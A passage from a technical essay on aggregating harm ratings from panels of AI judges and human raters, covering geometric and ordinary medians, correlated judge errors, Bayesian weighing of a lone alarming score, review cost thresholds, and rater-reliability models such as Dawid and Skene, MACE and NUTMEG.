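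On data without injected errors, the geometric median raised the error by at most 6.4%, and typically by about 1%. This increase is smaller than theory suggests for independent scores, probably because the three judges share much of their error, which no average can remove. When the researchers replaced scores with the correct score plus ordinary random noise as a control, the mean did slightly better than either kind of median, as theory predicts.

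These figures make a reasonable case for a robust average when some judges produce nonsense, but the gain depends heavily on the kind of nonsense. The ordinary median, taken attribute by attribute, did about as well as the geometric median on everything except random extremes. The error that the researchers observed directly in their judges was an unreadable reply, which the software turns into zeros. They found little difference between the methods on this error, but they count gaps of up to 0.3 as "little", and the gain in the headline case was only 0.27. The effect on unreadable replies is therefore hard to judge from their summary.

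Unreadable replies were also rarer than the injected errors, which replaced at least 10% of the scores. As given earlier, they averaged 0.6% on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, and UltraFeedback had none. The worst judge on HelpSteer 2 gave unreadable replies for 2.4% of the answers. The 33% rate that Acharya and colleagues attribute to the smallest judge is doubtful, because their chart for HelpSteer 3 shows no rate above 16% for any of the 13 judges. The totals fit only if the 33% belongs to one of the three Anthropic Claude models they added for that benchmark. With 100 comparisons, each failure changes a judge's rate by one percentage point.

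### How far bad scores can move the mean

Acharya and colleagues present the mean as unsafe in principle. They prove that its bias is unbounded as soon as any judge has a failure rate above zero, however many judges the panel has. If y is the correct score, α_i is the rate at which judge i fails and μ_i is the average of its failed scores, the bias of the mean of N judges is

(1/N) × [α_1(μ_1 − y) + … + α_N(μ_N − y)].

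The proof moves μ_i as far from the truth as necessary. Suppose one judge out of three fails 30% of the time. Its failed scores must be 10 points from the truth to shift the mean by one point on average, and 1,000 points away to shift it by 100. A larger panel doesn't help, because the failed scores can be proportionally farther from the truth.

A rating scale limits how far failed scores can bias the mean. If every score must lie on a scale of width W, no failed score can be more than W from the truth, so the bias is at most αW, where α is the average failure rate. On a harm scale from 0 to 10 with a failure rate of 10%, the limit is one point. On HelpSteer 2, where 0.6% of replies were unreadable and the scale is four points wide, it is 0.024 points.

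The claim of unbounded bias therefore applies only to software that accepts scores outside the scale, and a one-line validity check would reject those scores. The same check would remove most of the far-off values behind the factor of 540. With a scale from 0 to 4 and a correct score of 2, about 94% of those values are invalid, and an answer with five attributes would almost always have at least one invalid score. The check would also catch the injected zeros on UltraFeedback, since its scale starts at 1. Real judges did sometimes give scores outside the scale, but the lowest score in the released HelpSteer 2 data is −1.

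A bounded bias can still matter. One corrupted score among five can move the mean by up to two points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score of 9 raised the fever-medicine answer's mean from 1.25 to 2.8, past the developer's cut-off. The bound also applies to an average over many answers, so we can infer little from it about the few panels where the failures occur.

### Why more judges add so little

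Averaging reduces error because independent mistakes partly cancel out. Mistakes that judges share don't. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation γ. The variance of the mean of N judges is then

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)γ) / N.

If the judges are independent, γ is zero and the variance is σ²/N. A panel of N correlated judges is therefore only as precise as N / (1 + (N − 1)γ) independent ones, which is called the effective panel size. As N grows, the effective size levels off at 1/γ. With γ at 0.4, three judges count as 1.7 independent ones, nine count as 2.1, and a hundred count as 2.5.

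Acharya and colleagues used this formula to justify panels of three. They found average correlations of 0.49 on both HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, which put the ceiling at 2.0 and 1.4 judges. But these correlations are between the judges' raw scores, and the formula requires correlations between their errors. Two excellent judges will give very similar scores because some answers are better than others, even if their errors are unrelated. Acharya and colleagues also measured whether judges tend to be close to the correct score on the same answers. That correlation, between 0.45 and 0.53, is more relevant and makes a panel of three equivalent to about 1.5 judges.

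Studies that measured errors directly found similar ceilings. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected total of less than one if their errors had been independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, making them equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than giving an existing model a new prompt.

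In Kohli's tests, better averaging did little to make up for the judges' lack of independence. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the methods had access to the correct answers. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. The 21-judge panel did beat each of its members, so a panel can still be worth having.

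Shared errors also weaken the median's protection. If each of five judges independently misses a certain danger 10% of the time, the median misses it only when at least three of them do, which happens in 0.9% of cases. If they all miss it on the same answers, the median misses it in 10% of cases.

For the same reason, the theoretical guarantee for the geometric median is weak on small panels. If two of three judges are within one point of the truth, the geometric median is within 1.15 points of it, wherever the third judge lies. But the panel must first have enough judges that close. Acharya and colleagues' general theorem gives a bound that holds with some guaranteed probability, and for three independent judges the probability it guarantees is at most 31%. Their version for correlated judges guarantees nothing unless the effective panel size exceeds four. The bound also does not tighten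 as the panel grows. Acharya and colleagues still claim in the abstract on the conference site that the error shrinks with more judges, but they call that claim incorrect in the paper.

### When the minority is right

The contamination model requires most graders to be sound, and it defines the truth as the value around which the sound graders' scores centre. Suppose the fifth grader is the pharmacist and the fever-medicine answer deserves a 9. The four low scores, 80% of the total, are then the contamination, and the model's guarantees no longer apply. The median is too low by 8 points and the mean by 6.2. The developer can't detect this from the calculation, because the same five scores are also consistent with the 9 being the error.

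Graders may be right often enough to keep contamination well below one half on average, but it may not stay that low for the answers that matter most. Replies that the software can't read and scores from people clicking at random are separate accidents that seldom affect most of a panel at once. But whatever hides a danger from one grader tends to hide it from the others. The model's basic form assumes that graders fail independently, so it accounts for the accidents but not for this shared oversight.

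Acharya and colleagues' experiments also assume that extreme scores are errors. The researchers inserted errors at random, without regard to the answer, so every extreme score they added was wrong by construction. They also measured accuracy against existing ratings by people or GPT-4, so a judge who noticed something those raters had missed would have counted as inaccurate. The experiments show that the geometric median copes well with random faults, but they can't measure how often it would suppress a correct warning.

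One of the listed failures, a judge declining to score an answer for safety reasons, could be a warning. The software records these refusals as zeros, and the model treats the zeros as contamination. Some refusals are only reactions to an alarming word in a harmless answer. Others may occur because the answer is dangerous, and then the robust average removes the only sign of the danger. A developer can avoid this by recording refusals separately from scores.

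### What the mean and the median estimate

The median and the mean can differ even when no grader makes an error. Suppose that 80% of all competent graders would give an answer a 1 and the other 20% would give it a 9. As the panel grows, the median approaches 1 and the mean approaches 2.6. Adding graders makes both estimates more certain but doesn't bring them closer together, because the median and the mean estimate different quantities. Much of the theory of robust averages avoids this problem because, as Jaeckel observed, it usually assumes a symmetric distribution, for which the mean and the median are the same.

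The median is the better choice when there is one right score and scores far from it are mistakes. For example, if five graders only have to check a dose against a printed table, and four give a 1 while the fifth gives a 9, the fifth probably misread the table.

The mean is better when the scores differ because the answer affects people differently. Suppose each grader represents a fifth of the parents who will read the answer, and one group owns a stronger version of the medicine, for which the stated dose is dangerous. With the original five scores, the average harm per parent is 2.8, and multiplying it by the number of parents gives the total harm. The median of 1 describes a typical parent and leaves out the group in danger. This use of the mean assumes that points of harm add up, so that one 9 is as bad as nine 1s, but few rating scales are designed to ensure this.

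The choice also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The median has the smallest total distance to the scores, so it is the best choice if rating an answer one point too low is as bad as rating it one point too high. For harm, rating too low is usually worse. If each of the five scores is equally likely to be right, the best combined score is 1 when a point too low is less than 1.5 times as bad as a point too high, 2 when it is between 1.5 and 4 times as bad, and 9 when it is more than 4 times as bad.

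## How much evidence one alarming score carries

The earlier calculation of the trade-off between rating an answer too low and too high assumed that each of the five scores was equally likely to be right. A single alarming score can be much more or much less likely to be right than that, depending on how often graders notice real harm, how often they raise false alarms, and how common harm is.

### The likelihood ratio

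If scores of 5 or more count as flags, one grader on the fever-medicine panel raised a flag and the other four did not. Counting flags ignores how high the flagged score was, but it requires estimating only two rates for each grader.

Let s be the graders' sensitivity and f their false-alarm rate. Suppose that all n graders have the same two rates, and that their decisions are independent once we know whether the output is harmful. The probability that a particular k graders flag the output and the others don't is then s^k × (1 − s)^(n − k) if it is harmful, and f^k × (1 − f)^(n − k) if it is harmless. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

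(s/f)^k × ((1 − s)/(1 − f))^(n − k)

By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing the flags are the odds before multiplied by this ratio. (The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm.)

Suppose that 1% of outputs are harmful, so the odds start at 1 to 99, and that f is 2%. If the harm is hard to see and s is only 30%, each flag multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.02, or 15, and each grader who doesn't flag the output multiplies them by 0.70/0.98, or 0.714. If one of five graders flags the output, the odds rise by a factor of 3.9, and the probability of harm rises from 1% to 3.8%. If two of the five flag it, the probability rises to 45%.

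If the harm is easy to see and s is 90%, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 45, but each silence multiplies them by 0.102. Together, one flag and four silences lower the probability of harm from 1% to 0.005%, because the other graders would almost certainly have seen a real danger too.

| Flags out of five | Ratio, s = 30% | Probability of harm | Ratio, s = 90% | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
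| 0 | 0.19 | 0.19% | 0.00001 | 0.00001% |
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.8% | 0.005 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 82 | 45% | 2.2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1,722 | 95% | 949 | 91% |

Lone flags can matter even when most of them are wrong. If 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are harmful and s is 30%, about 360 of the harmful outputs get exactly one flag, 309 get two, 163 get three or more, and 168 get none. Another 9,131 lone flags fall on harmless outputs. A developer who ignores lone flags avoids those false alarms but misses the largest group of harmful outputs.

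The developer may not know how visible a danger is. With five graders and f at 2%, a lone flag raises the probability of harm if s is between 2% and about 58%, and lowers it if s is higher. The increase is largest when s is 1/n, or 20% here, but even then the probability reaches only 4.3%.

Using an average sensitivity is risky. Suppose half of the harmful outputs are easy to see (s = 90%) and half are hard (s = 30%). The average is 60%, which gives a ratio of 0.83 in the formula, so a lone flag would be slight evidence against harm. The correct calculation averages the ratios for the two groups, 0.005 for the easy outputs and 3.9 for the hard ones. The result is about 1.95, which raises the probability of harm to 1.9%. If an output with a lone flag is harmful, it is almost certainly one of the hard cases.

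Describing each grader by a single accuracy figure is worse still. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) gives the best rule for independent graders who are equally accurate on both kinds of case. Each verdict adds or subtracts log(a/(1 − a)), where a is the grader's accuracy, so a flag and a silence from equally accurate graders cancel out. The graders with s at 30% and f at 2% are right on 97.3% of all outputs, mainly because most outputs are harmless. With a at 97.3%, one flag and four silences would give odds of about 48,000 to 1 against harm, even before accounting for how rare harm is. When the two rates are kept separate, one flag from these graders outweighs eight silences.

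### When a second look pays

Even a probability of 3.8% can justify a review. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) illustrates the general point with credit cards: a bank can rationally refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate.

The break-even point comes from comparing the two possible errors. Let p be the probability of harm, B the net benefit of reviewing a harmful output, and H the cost of reviewing a harmless one. On average, a review gains pB and loses (1 − p)H, so it pays if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which is the same as

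p > 1/(1 + B/H).

Doctors have the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) attributes it to Pauker and Kassirer. At a p of 3.8%, (1 − p)/p is about 25, so a second look is worthwhile if the benefit of catching a harmful output is more than about 25 times the burden of a needless review. The ratio is 1.2 with two flags and about 20,000 for a lone flag on a danger that is easy to see.

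B is what the developer saves by avoiding the miss, minus the cost of the review. If every review costs the same, a miss must cost about 26 times as much as a review. Subtracting the review cost makes little difference here, but Elkan found that the losses in a widely used table of bank-loan costs were measured from inconsistent starting points, which can change the decision. B is also lower if the reviewer sometimes overlooks the harm. If the reviewer catches 80% of harmful outputs, a miss must cost about 33 times as much as a review.

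Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the losses. If "harmful" means that the answer states a dangerous dose, the loss from a miss should allow for parents who check the label and never give that dose. If it means that a child is poisoned, p already accounts for those parents, and the loss should be that of a poisoning.

A majority vote requires three flags out of five, no matter how serious a miss would be. When the harm is hard to see, three flags correspond to a 95% probability of harm.

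### What shared errors do to the calculation

The formula multiplies the graders' ratios together, which treats each grader's failure to raise an alarm as independent evidence. Elkan notes that classifiers that assume independence in this way usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they tend to rank cases correctly. He recommends finding the cut-off by experiment instead of trusting the calculated probability.

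Suppose the four silent graders are really one AI judge running under four names, and always agree. Their four silences then provide only as much evidence as one. If the danger is hard to see, the lone flag now raises the probability of harm to 9.8% instead of 3.8%. If the danger is easy to see, the lone flag no longer lowers the probability of harm, which is now 4.4% instead of 1%.

Shared errors can also make flags look like stronger evidence than they are. If two graders always make the same decision, their two flags count as one. With s at 30%, the probability of harm is then 5.2%, not the 45% that two independent flags would give. An alarming word in a harmless answer could easily lead both graders to flag it.

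Shared blind spots matter most when the graders agree that nothing is wrong. With s at 90%, an output that none of five independent graders flags has about a one in nine million chance of being harmful. But if 10% of harmful outputs fall in a blind spot that all the graders share, and the graders flag those no more often than harmless ones, the chance rises to about one in a thousand. Adding more graders with the same blind spot barely lowers it. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this problem for legal evidence, archaeology and cryptographic tests in *Too good to be true*, and found that even a surprisingly low rate of shared failure makes high confidence very hard to reach.

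AI judges often share blind spots like this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of one set of comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At those error rates, this means that when one judge was wrong, each of the others had roughly a 60% chance of being wrong too, compared with about 8% if their errors had been independent.

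On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. The three judges averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Choosing between two answers is a different task from flagging harm, so these correlations may not carry over exactly. Still, they give a developer little reason to treat three frontier models that flag nothing as three independent checks.

Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models overlapped much less, with a correlation of only 0.07 on the first dataset. A weaker judge may be useful on a panel because it fails on different outputs. But a different type of judge can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, one decision model made 84 confident errors, and the median of three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

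The weight of a lone flag depends on which graders' errors overlap as well as on the average overlap, so replacing n in the formula with the effective panel size does not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues show that errors concentrated in a small group of judges can make majority decisions less reliable even as the measured correlation falls.

### Why the same scores can have opposite causes

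All these calculations take s and f as given. The scores of a single panel can't supply them.

A harmful answer whose danger only one grader in five can recognise could easily receive scores of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 9. So could a harmless answer that one grader in five wrongly rates as dangerous. If both kinds of answer produce those scores equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the scores don't change the probability of harm. The mean, the median or any other formula applied to these scores gives the same result for both answers, so a decision based on that result alone will be wrong for one of them. A panel of 1,000 graders wouldn't help, since about 200 would flag each answer.

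Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, prove a more general version. They imagine asking a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). Two-thirds of the crowd say yes to each question, with 67% confidence, and the rest say no, with 83% confidence. The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, but the right answers are opposite. For any set of votes and confidence levels, and any possible answer, they construct background probabilities under which that answer would be correct and people would have responded that way. This holds even for an unlimited number of people who reason perfectly.

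*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2023) describes a similar result by Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky. Without very strong assumptions about the information people receive, even infinitely many of their beliefs aren't enough to settle the question.

Pooling many outputs does not automatically remove the ambiguity either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for the share of cases that a judge marks as positive. For harm flags, this share is θs + (1 − θ)f, where θ is the true share of harmful outputs. With the earlier figures (θ = 1%, s = 30%, f = 2%), the grader flags 2.28% of outputs. A perfect grader would flag the same share if 2.28% of outputs were harmful, and a grader with a 2.28% false-alarm rate would do so if no outputs were harmful.

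The pattern of agreement among several graders over many outputs is more informative than a single score. Statistical models can use it to estimate each grader's error rates without any known answers. They still have to determine which of two opposing groups is usually right, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the majority vote for this. That is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but if most graders routinely miss a certain danger, the few who see it will look unreliable.

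### Information that can separate the two cases

A single flag can raise or lower the probability of harm, depending on which grader gives it. Suppose the pharmacist on the panel has a sensitivity of 80% for dosing errors and a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the other four graders each have a sensitivity of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If the pharmacist gives the only flag, the probability of harm rises from 1% to about 36%. If one of the others gives the only flag, it falls to 0.8%. The five scores are the same in both cases, so a developer who discards the graders' names before combining the scores loses the most useful evidence.

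A developer can learn these rates by mixing in test items with known answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimate a judge's rates by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels.

Sensitivity is hard to measure when harm is rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten harmful ones, and an estimated sensitivity (s) of 30% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The developer can add more harmful items, but if they are more obvious than real failures, the estimate will be too high. The false-alarm rate (f) matters just as much. With s at 30%, a lone flag raises the probability of harm to 7.0% if f is 1%, but only to 2.1% if f is 4%. The answer key must also come from someone who can recognize the danger. If the experts who write it miss the adult dose, the pharmacist's correct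 flag will count as a false alarm.

Stated reasons also help because someone can check them directly. Comparing "This is the adult dose" with a dosing table takes a minute and settles the matter, whoever raised the flag. A reason can reveal that the software mistook the 9 in "a child of 9 kg" for the score. If the other graders' reasons praise the answer's tone and never mention the dose, their failure to raise a flag is only weak evidence that the dose is safe.

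Asking the same grader again can catch slips. If half of all false alarms are slips that never recur, and correct flags always recur, a repeated flag doubles the odds that the flag is correct, raising the probability from 3.8% to 7.3%. Repetition can't expose an error that the grader makes every time. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, sampled each of five language models 25 times per question at two settings of randomness. Raising the randomness changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

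Prelec and colleagues suggest also asking graders what share of the others will flag the output, then choosing the answer that is more popular than the graders predicted. Suppose that on dosing questions 20% of graders flag a dangerous answer and 2% flag a safe one, while on violent fiction 80% flag a harmful story and 20% flag a harmless one. A 20% flag rate is then a warning sign for a dosing answer but reassuring for a story. Graders who know these patterns would predict a rate below 20% for the dosing answer and above 20% for the story, so comparing the actual rate with their predictions points to the right answer in both cases.

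When people answered 490 questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art questions are the most similar to harm scoring, because expensive works are rare. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all relied on the same knowledge that most works are cheap, and the vote counted that knowledge once for each person. Graders who all know that most answers are harmless could make the same mistake.

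The evidence for using the method with AI judges is discouraging. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried it on their five open-weight models and found no consistent improvement over a single answer. On one set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the method's recommendation was right 80% of the time. The method needs a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to miss it, and there was rarely such a minority among these models.

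### Rejection rules as insurance

Anscombe and Guttman compared rejection rules to fire insurance because they thought statisticians were asking the wrong question. Most earlier writers had treated a rejection rule as a significance test and argued about how often it should reject good data. But a chemist who uses such a rule every day wants protection from gross errors, not a study of whether they occur. Like someone buying fire insurance, the chemist should ask what the policy costs, how much it protects, and how great the danger is.

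Anscombe and Guttman considered a 2% increase in variance acceptable, about the same as the loss from rounding readings to the nearest half standard deviation. For five readings whose normal spread is known in advance, their formulas give a rejection limit of 2.87 standard deviations from the mean. With this limit, the rule rejects about one good reading in 760 and misses a single bad reading about 2% of the time if its error is 5.8 standard deviations.

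The rule works far worse if the spread must be estimated from the same few readings. With three readings and a 2% premium, it can reject the highest or lowest reading only if that reading is at least 82 times as far from the middle reading as the opposite extreme is. Anscombe and Guttman called this "utterly useless and absurd".

The insurance view suits harm scoring in one important respect, because a developer who applies a fixed rule to millions of outputs should judge it by its long-run effects. However, those effects need to be measured in different units. In the example with 100,000 outputs, deleting every lone flag avoids 9,131 needless reviews (the protection) but loses 360 correct warnings (the premium). The policy is worthwhile only if the net benefit of catching a harmful output is less than 9,131/360, or about 25, times the burden of a needless review. Variance would give a very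 different answer because it treats errors in either direction as equally bad.

Two of Anscombe and Guttman's assumptions also fit poorly here. The first is that whatever spoils one reading is unrelated to the correct value and to the other readings. Hidden dangers violate this assumption, as they do the contamination model's. The second is that the rule must be impartial, meaning it uses no prior knowledge about the quantities being estimated.

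They illustrate a drawback of impartiality with an experiment of nine readings, three of which look equally suspicious. An impartial rule can't single out one of the three, so following it might mean rejecting them all and scrapping the experiment. But the experimenter may notice that one of them, 13.9, would look ordinary as 3.9, and guess that the first digit was a mistake.

Anscombe and Guttman saw rejecting a reading as a last resort. They expected people to check or repeat a suspicious reading if they could, and to report genuine outliers even when leaving them out of the average. Unlike a chemist, who may have used up the sample, a developer still has the AI's answer and can ask someone to read it again.

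## Telling careless human raters from dissenting ones

Rereading doubtful answers takes time, so developers also try to work out from existing ratings which human raters to trust. It's impossible to tell from one score whether a lone dissenter was careless or right, but most raters score many answers, and their records contain more information. Several statistical models use these records to estimate each rater's reliability and the correct labels together. Unlike the ITU's screening of television viewers, these models keep every rater on the panel and give unreliable ones less weight.

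### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

A developer could count each rater's mistakes if it knew which answers were harmful, and could calculate the probability that an answer was harmful if it knew how often each rater made mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both when neither is known. They had patient records in mind, where observers make errors and nobody knows the true facts. For raters who either flag an answer as harmful or don't, the algorithm works as follows.

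1. Give each answer a starting probability q of being harmful, such as the share of its raters who flagged it.
2. Estimate the share of harmful answers, π, as the average of q. Estimate each rater's sensitivity s by adding up q over the answers that the rater flagged and dividing by the total of q over all the answers that the rater saw. Estimate the false-alarm rate f in the same way, with 1 − q in place of q.
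3. Recalculate each answer's odds of harm. Start from π/(1 − π), multiply by s/f for each rater who flagged the answer, and multiply by (1 − s)/(1 − f) for each rater who saw it and didn't.
4. Convert the odds back into probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule again, with separate rates for each rater. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure, though *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) notes that it finds only a local maximum. Another starting point may therefore lead to a different solution. The version of the procedure in *SkillAggregation* (2024) leaves out π, which amounts to assuming that half of all answers are harmful. If the real share is 1%, this overstates the odds of harm by a factor of 99.

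On a scale with more than two steps, the algorithm needs a table for each rater that gives the probability of each score for each true score. A scale from 0 to 10 requires 110 separate probabilities per rater. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that this approach treats the scores as unrelated categories, so it ignores that an 8 is closer to a 9 than a 1 is. The approach also doesn't allow for some answers being harder to judge than others.

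*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two further assumptions: each rater behaves the same way on all answers with the same true label, and raters' errors are independent once that label is fixed. Both assumptions fail when an answer contains a danger that only an expert can see.

### How the algorithm marks down the rater who is right

Suppose the pharmacist and four ordinary raters each label the same 100 answers. Ten answers are obviously dangerous, five contain a wrong dose that only the pharmacist notices, and the rest are harmless.

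| Answers | Number | Four ordinary raters | Pharmacist | Truth | Algorithm's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly dangerous | 10 | all flag | flags | harmful | harmful |
| Wrong dose | 5 | none flag | flags | harmful | harmless |
| No danger | 85 | none flag | doesn't flag | harmless | harmless |

The wrong-dose answers start with a probability of harm, q, of 20%, because one rater in five flagged them. Step 2 then estimates the ordinary raters' sensitivity at 91% and the pharmacist's false-alarm rate at 4.5%. At these rates, four ordinary raters would almost never all miss the same danger, so step 3 lowers q to 0.02%. After a few more rounds it is practically zero. The final estimates put the ordinary raters' sensitivity at 100%, when it is really 67%, and the pharmacist's false-alarm rate at 5.6%, when it is really zero. A developer who used these estimates to decide which raters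 to keep would rank the pharmacist last, although the pharmacist is the best rater.

A better starting point wouldn't help much. The algorithm stays at the correct labels if it starts there, but under the model's assumptions the wrong solution makes the observed flags more than two trillion times as probable as the correct one does. This is because four raters who each missed a third of all dangers independently would hardly ever miss exactly the same five.

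Confirming some of the pharmacist's warnings doesn't help much either. If an expert checks one of the five answers and the developer locks its label as harmful, the estimated probability of harm for each of the other four stays at 0.02%. Even if the expert confirms four of them, the fifth rises only to about 10%. The algorithm uses a single sensitivity per rater for all kinds of harm, and the ordinary raters' sensitivities stay high because they catch obvious dangers.

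The result changes if the developer runs the algorithm on dosing answers alone. The ordinary raters never flag any of these, so their silence doesn't affect the estimates, and the five answers stay at the initial 20%. Confirming one warning then raises the other four to 100%, while refuting one lowers them to zero. The check now affects the other answers, though a single check doesn't justify such a large change.

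Separating the topics leaves fewer cases for each estimate, and harmful cases are already scarce. If 1% of answers are harmful, a rater who labels 200 answers will see about two harmful ones. A rater with a true sensitivity of 80% would flag exactly one of the two 32% of the time, and a rater with a true sensitivity of 30% would do so 42% of the time, so that result hardly distinguishes them. The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate because almost all the answers are harmless.

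Small samples can also produce extreme estimates. If the rater flags both harmful answers, the estimated sensitivity is 100%. Step 3 then multiplies the odds of harm by zero whenever this rater doesn't flag an answer, regardless of the other raters' scores. A common remedy is to add one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each rater's record, which turns two out of two into three out of four, or 75%.

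### Spammers and severe raters

MACE, a model that Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, needs fewer numbers per rater. Its main idea, as described in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), is that on each answer a rater either tries and gives the true label, or "spams" and picks a label by habit. The model estimates how often each rater tries, which is called competence, and which labels the rater picks when spamming.

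Suppose a rater makes an effort on 60% of answers and flags 10% of the rest at random. Their sensitivity is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%, and their false-alarm rate is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. The difference between the two always equals the rater's competence, here 60%. This makes MACE good at catching people who click "harmless" every time. When 99% of answers are harmless, they are right 99% of the time and agree with nearly everyone, but their sensitivity and false-alarm rate are both zero, so their competence is also zero.

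However, MACE assumes that a rater who makes an effort is always right, so an honest mistake can be explained only as spam. The same problem arises with a correct label that the other raters missed. Under the wrong solution from the table, the pharmacist appears to spam on 5.6% of answers and to always pick "harmful" when spamming.

Educational testing has a different tradition, because examiners are seldom spammers but some mark more strictly than others. The many-facet Rasch model, widely used for essays and oral exams, gives each examiner a severity. Adapted to harm scores, it is

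log(P_k / P_(k − 1)) = h + c − t_k.

P_k is the probability that the rater gives the score k, h is the harmfulness of the answer, c is the rater's severity, and t_k measures how hard it is to move from a score of k − 1 to k. Raising c by 2 multiplies the odds of each step up by about 7.4. On a yes-or-no scale, a rater with average severity might have a 20% chance of flagging a borderline answer, and a rater 2 units more severe would have a 65% chance. After estimating c from many answers, the developer can remove its effect without discarding any scores. The raters must have scored some of the same answers, or be linked through other raters, because otherwise a rater's high average could come from either severity or a more harmful batch of answers.

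Severity models are less useful for a rater who is strict about one thing, like the Thai bar examiner who gave low marks only on the contested items, than for raters who are strict about everything. Users of these models also check whether each rater's scores fit the model's predictions after adjusting for severity. The pharmacist would fail this check, because five flags on apparently harmless answers look erratic for someone who agrees with the panel on the other 95.

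### Letting groups have different right answers

All these models assume that each answer has one true label. NUTMEG, an extension of MACE by Ivey and colleagues, instead assumes that each group of raters has its own true label for each item, and that a rater who makes an effort gives the group's label. The developer has to specify which group each rater belongs to. If raters from one group agree with each other and differ from everyone else, NUTMEG can treat their label as a real difference of opinion, where MACE would treat it as spam.

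Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority. Five raters labelled each of 500 items, choosing between two labels. They varied the share of items on which the groups truly disagreed from 0 to 100%, and the average rate of spam from 0 to 25%. They compared NUTMEG with a majority vote, Dawid and Skene's algorithm, MACE and two other models.

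The more often the groups disagreed, the worse the five older methods did at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them and remained about as accurate for the majority. Its estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer who relies on MACE may therefore mistake careful raters who disagree for poor ones.

NUTMEG makes more mistakes when few minority raters rate each item. In a second simulation, with 10% spam and disagreement on 20% of items, the minority made up 30% of the raters in one pool and 10% in another. NUTMEG recovered 92% of the minority's labels from five ratings per item in the first pool, but needed more than 15 per item to do as well in the second. Five raters from the first pool and 15 from the second would both include 1.5 minority members on average, so the number of minority raters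 per item seems to matter more than the size of the panel.

When no minority rater has seen an item, NUTMEG can infer the missing label from the minority's labels on other items that the remaining groups rated the same way. If an answer contains a danger that only the minority would notice, it can therefore receive the label the minority usually gives to answers that look harmless to everyone else. NUTMEG also overestimates disagreement when true disagreement is very rare, because a single stray label then has a large effect. Developers looking for rare harms would often be working with such data.

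The test favoured NUTMEG because the simulated raters behaved much as it assumes, with no differences of opinion within a group. Ivey and colleagues also used real ratings to train models to predict each group's labels. Training on NUTMEG's labels produced better predictions than the alternatives for politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Demographic groups also don't help distinguish a lone pharmacist's dissent from carelessness, unless the developer recorded the raters' professions.

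### Asking raters to predict the others

The "surprisingly popular" method of Prelec and colleagues picks the answer that is more popular than the raters predicted. It needs no groups or past records, but it has other requirements that a harm panel may not meet.

In the earlier dosing example, 20% of raters flag a dangerous answer and 2% flag a safe one. If 10% of the answers are dangerous, raters who know these figures can use their own impression as evidence. A rater who flags an answer will put the probability of danger at 53% and predict a flag rate of 11.5%. One who doesn't will put the probability at 8% and predict 3.5%. If the answer is dangerous, the average prediction is 5.1% and the actual rate is 20%, so flags are surprisingly popular. If it is safe, the average prediction is 3.7% and the actual rate is 2%, so they aren't. The method works because every rater's prediction lies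 between the two possible flag rates.

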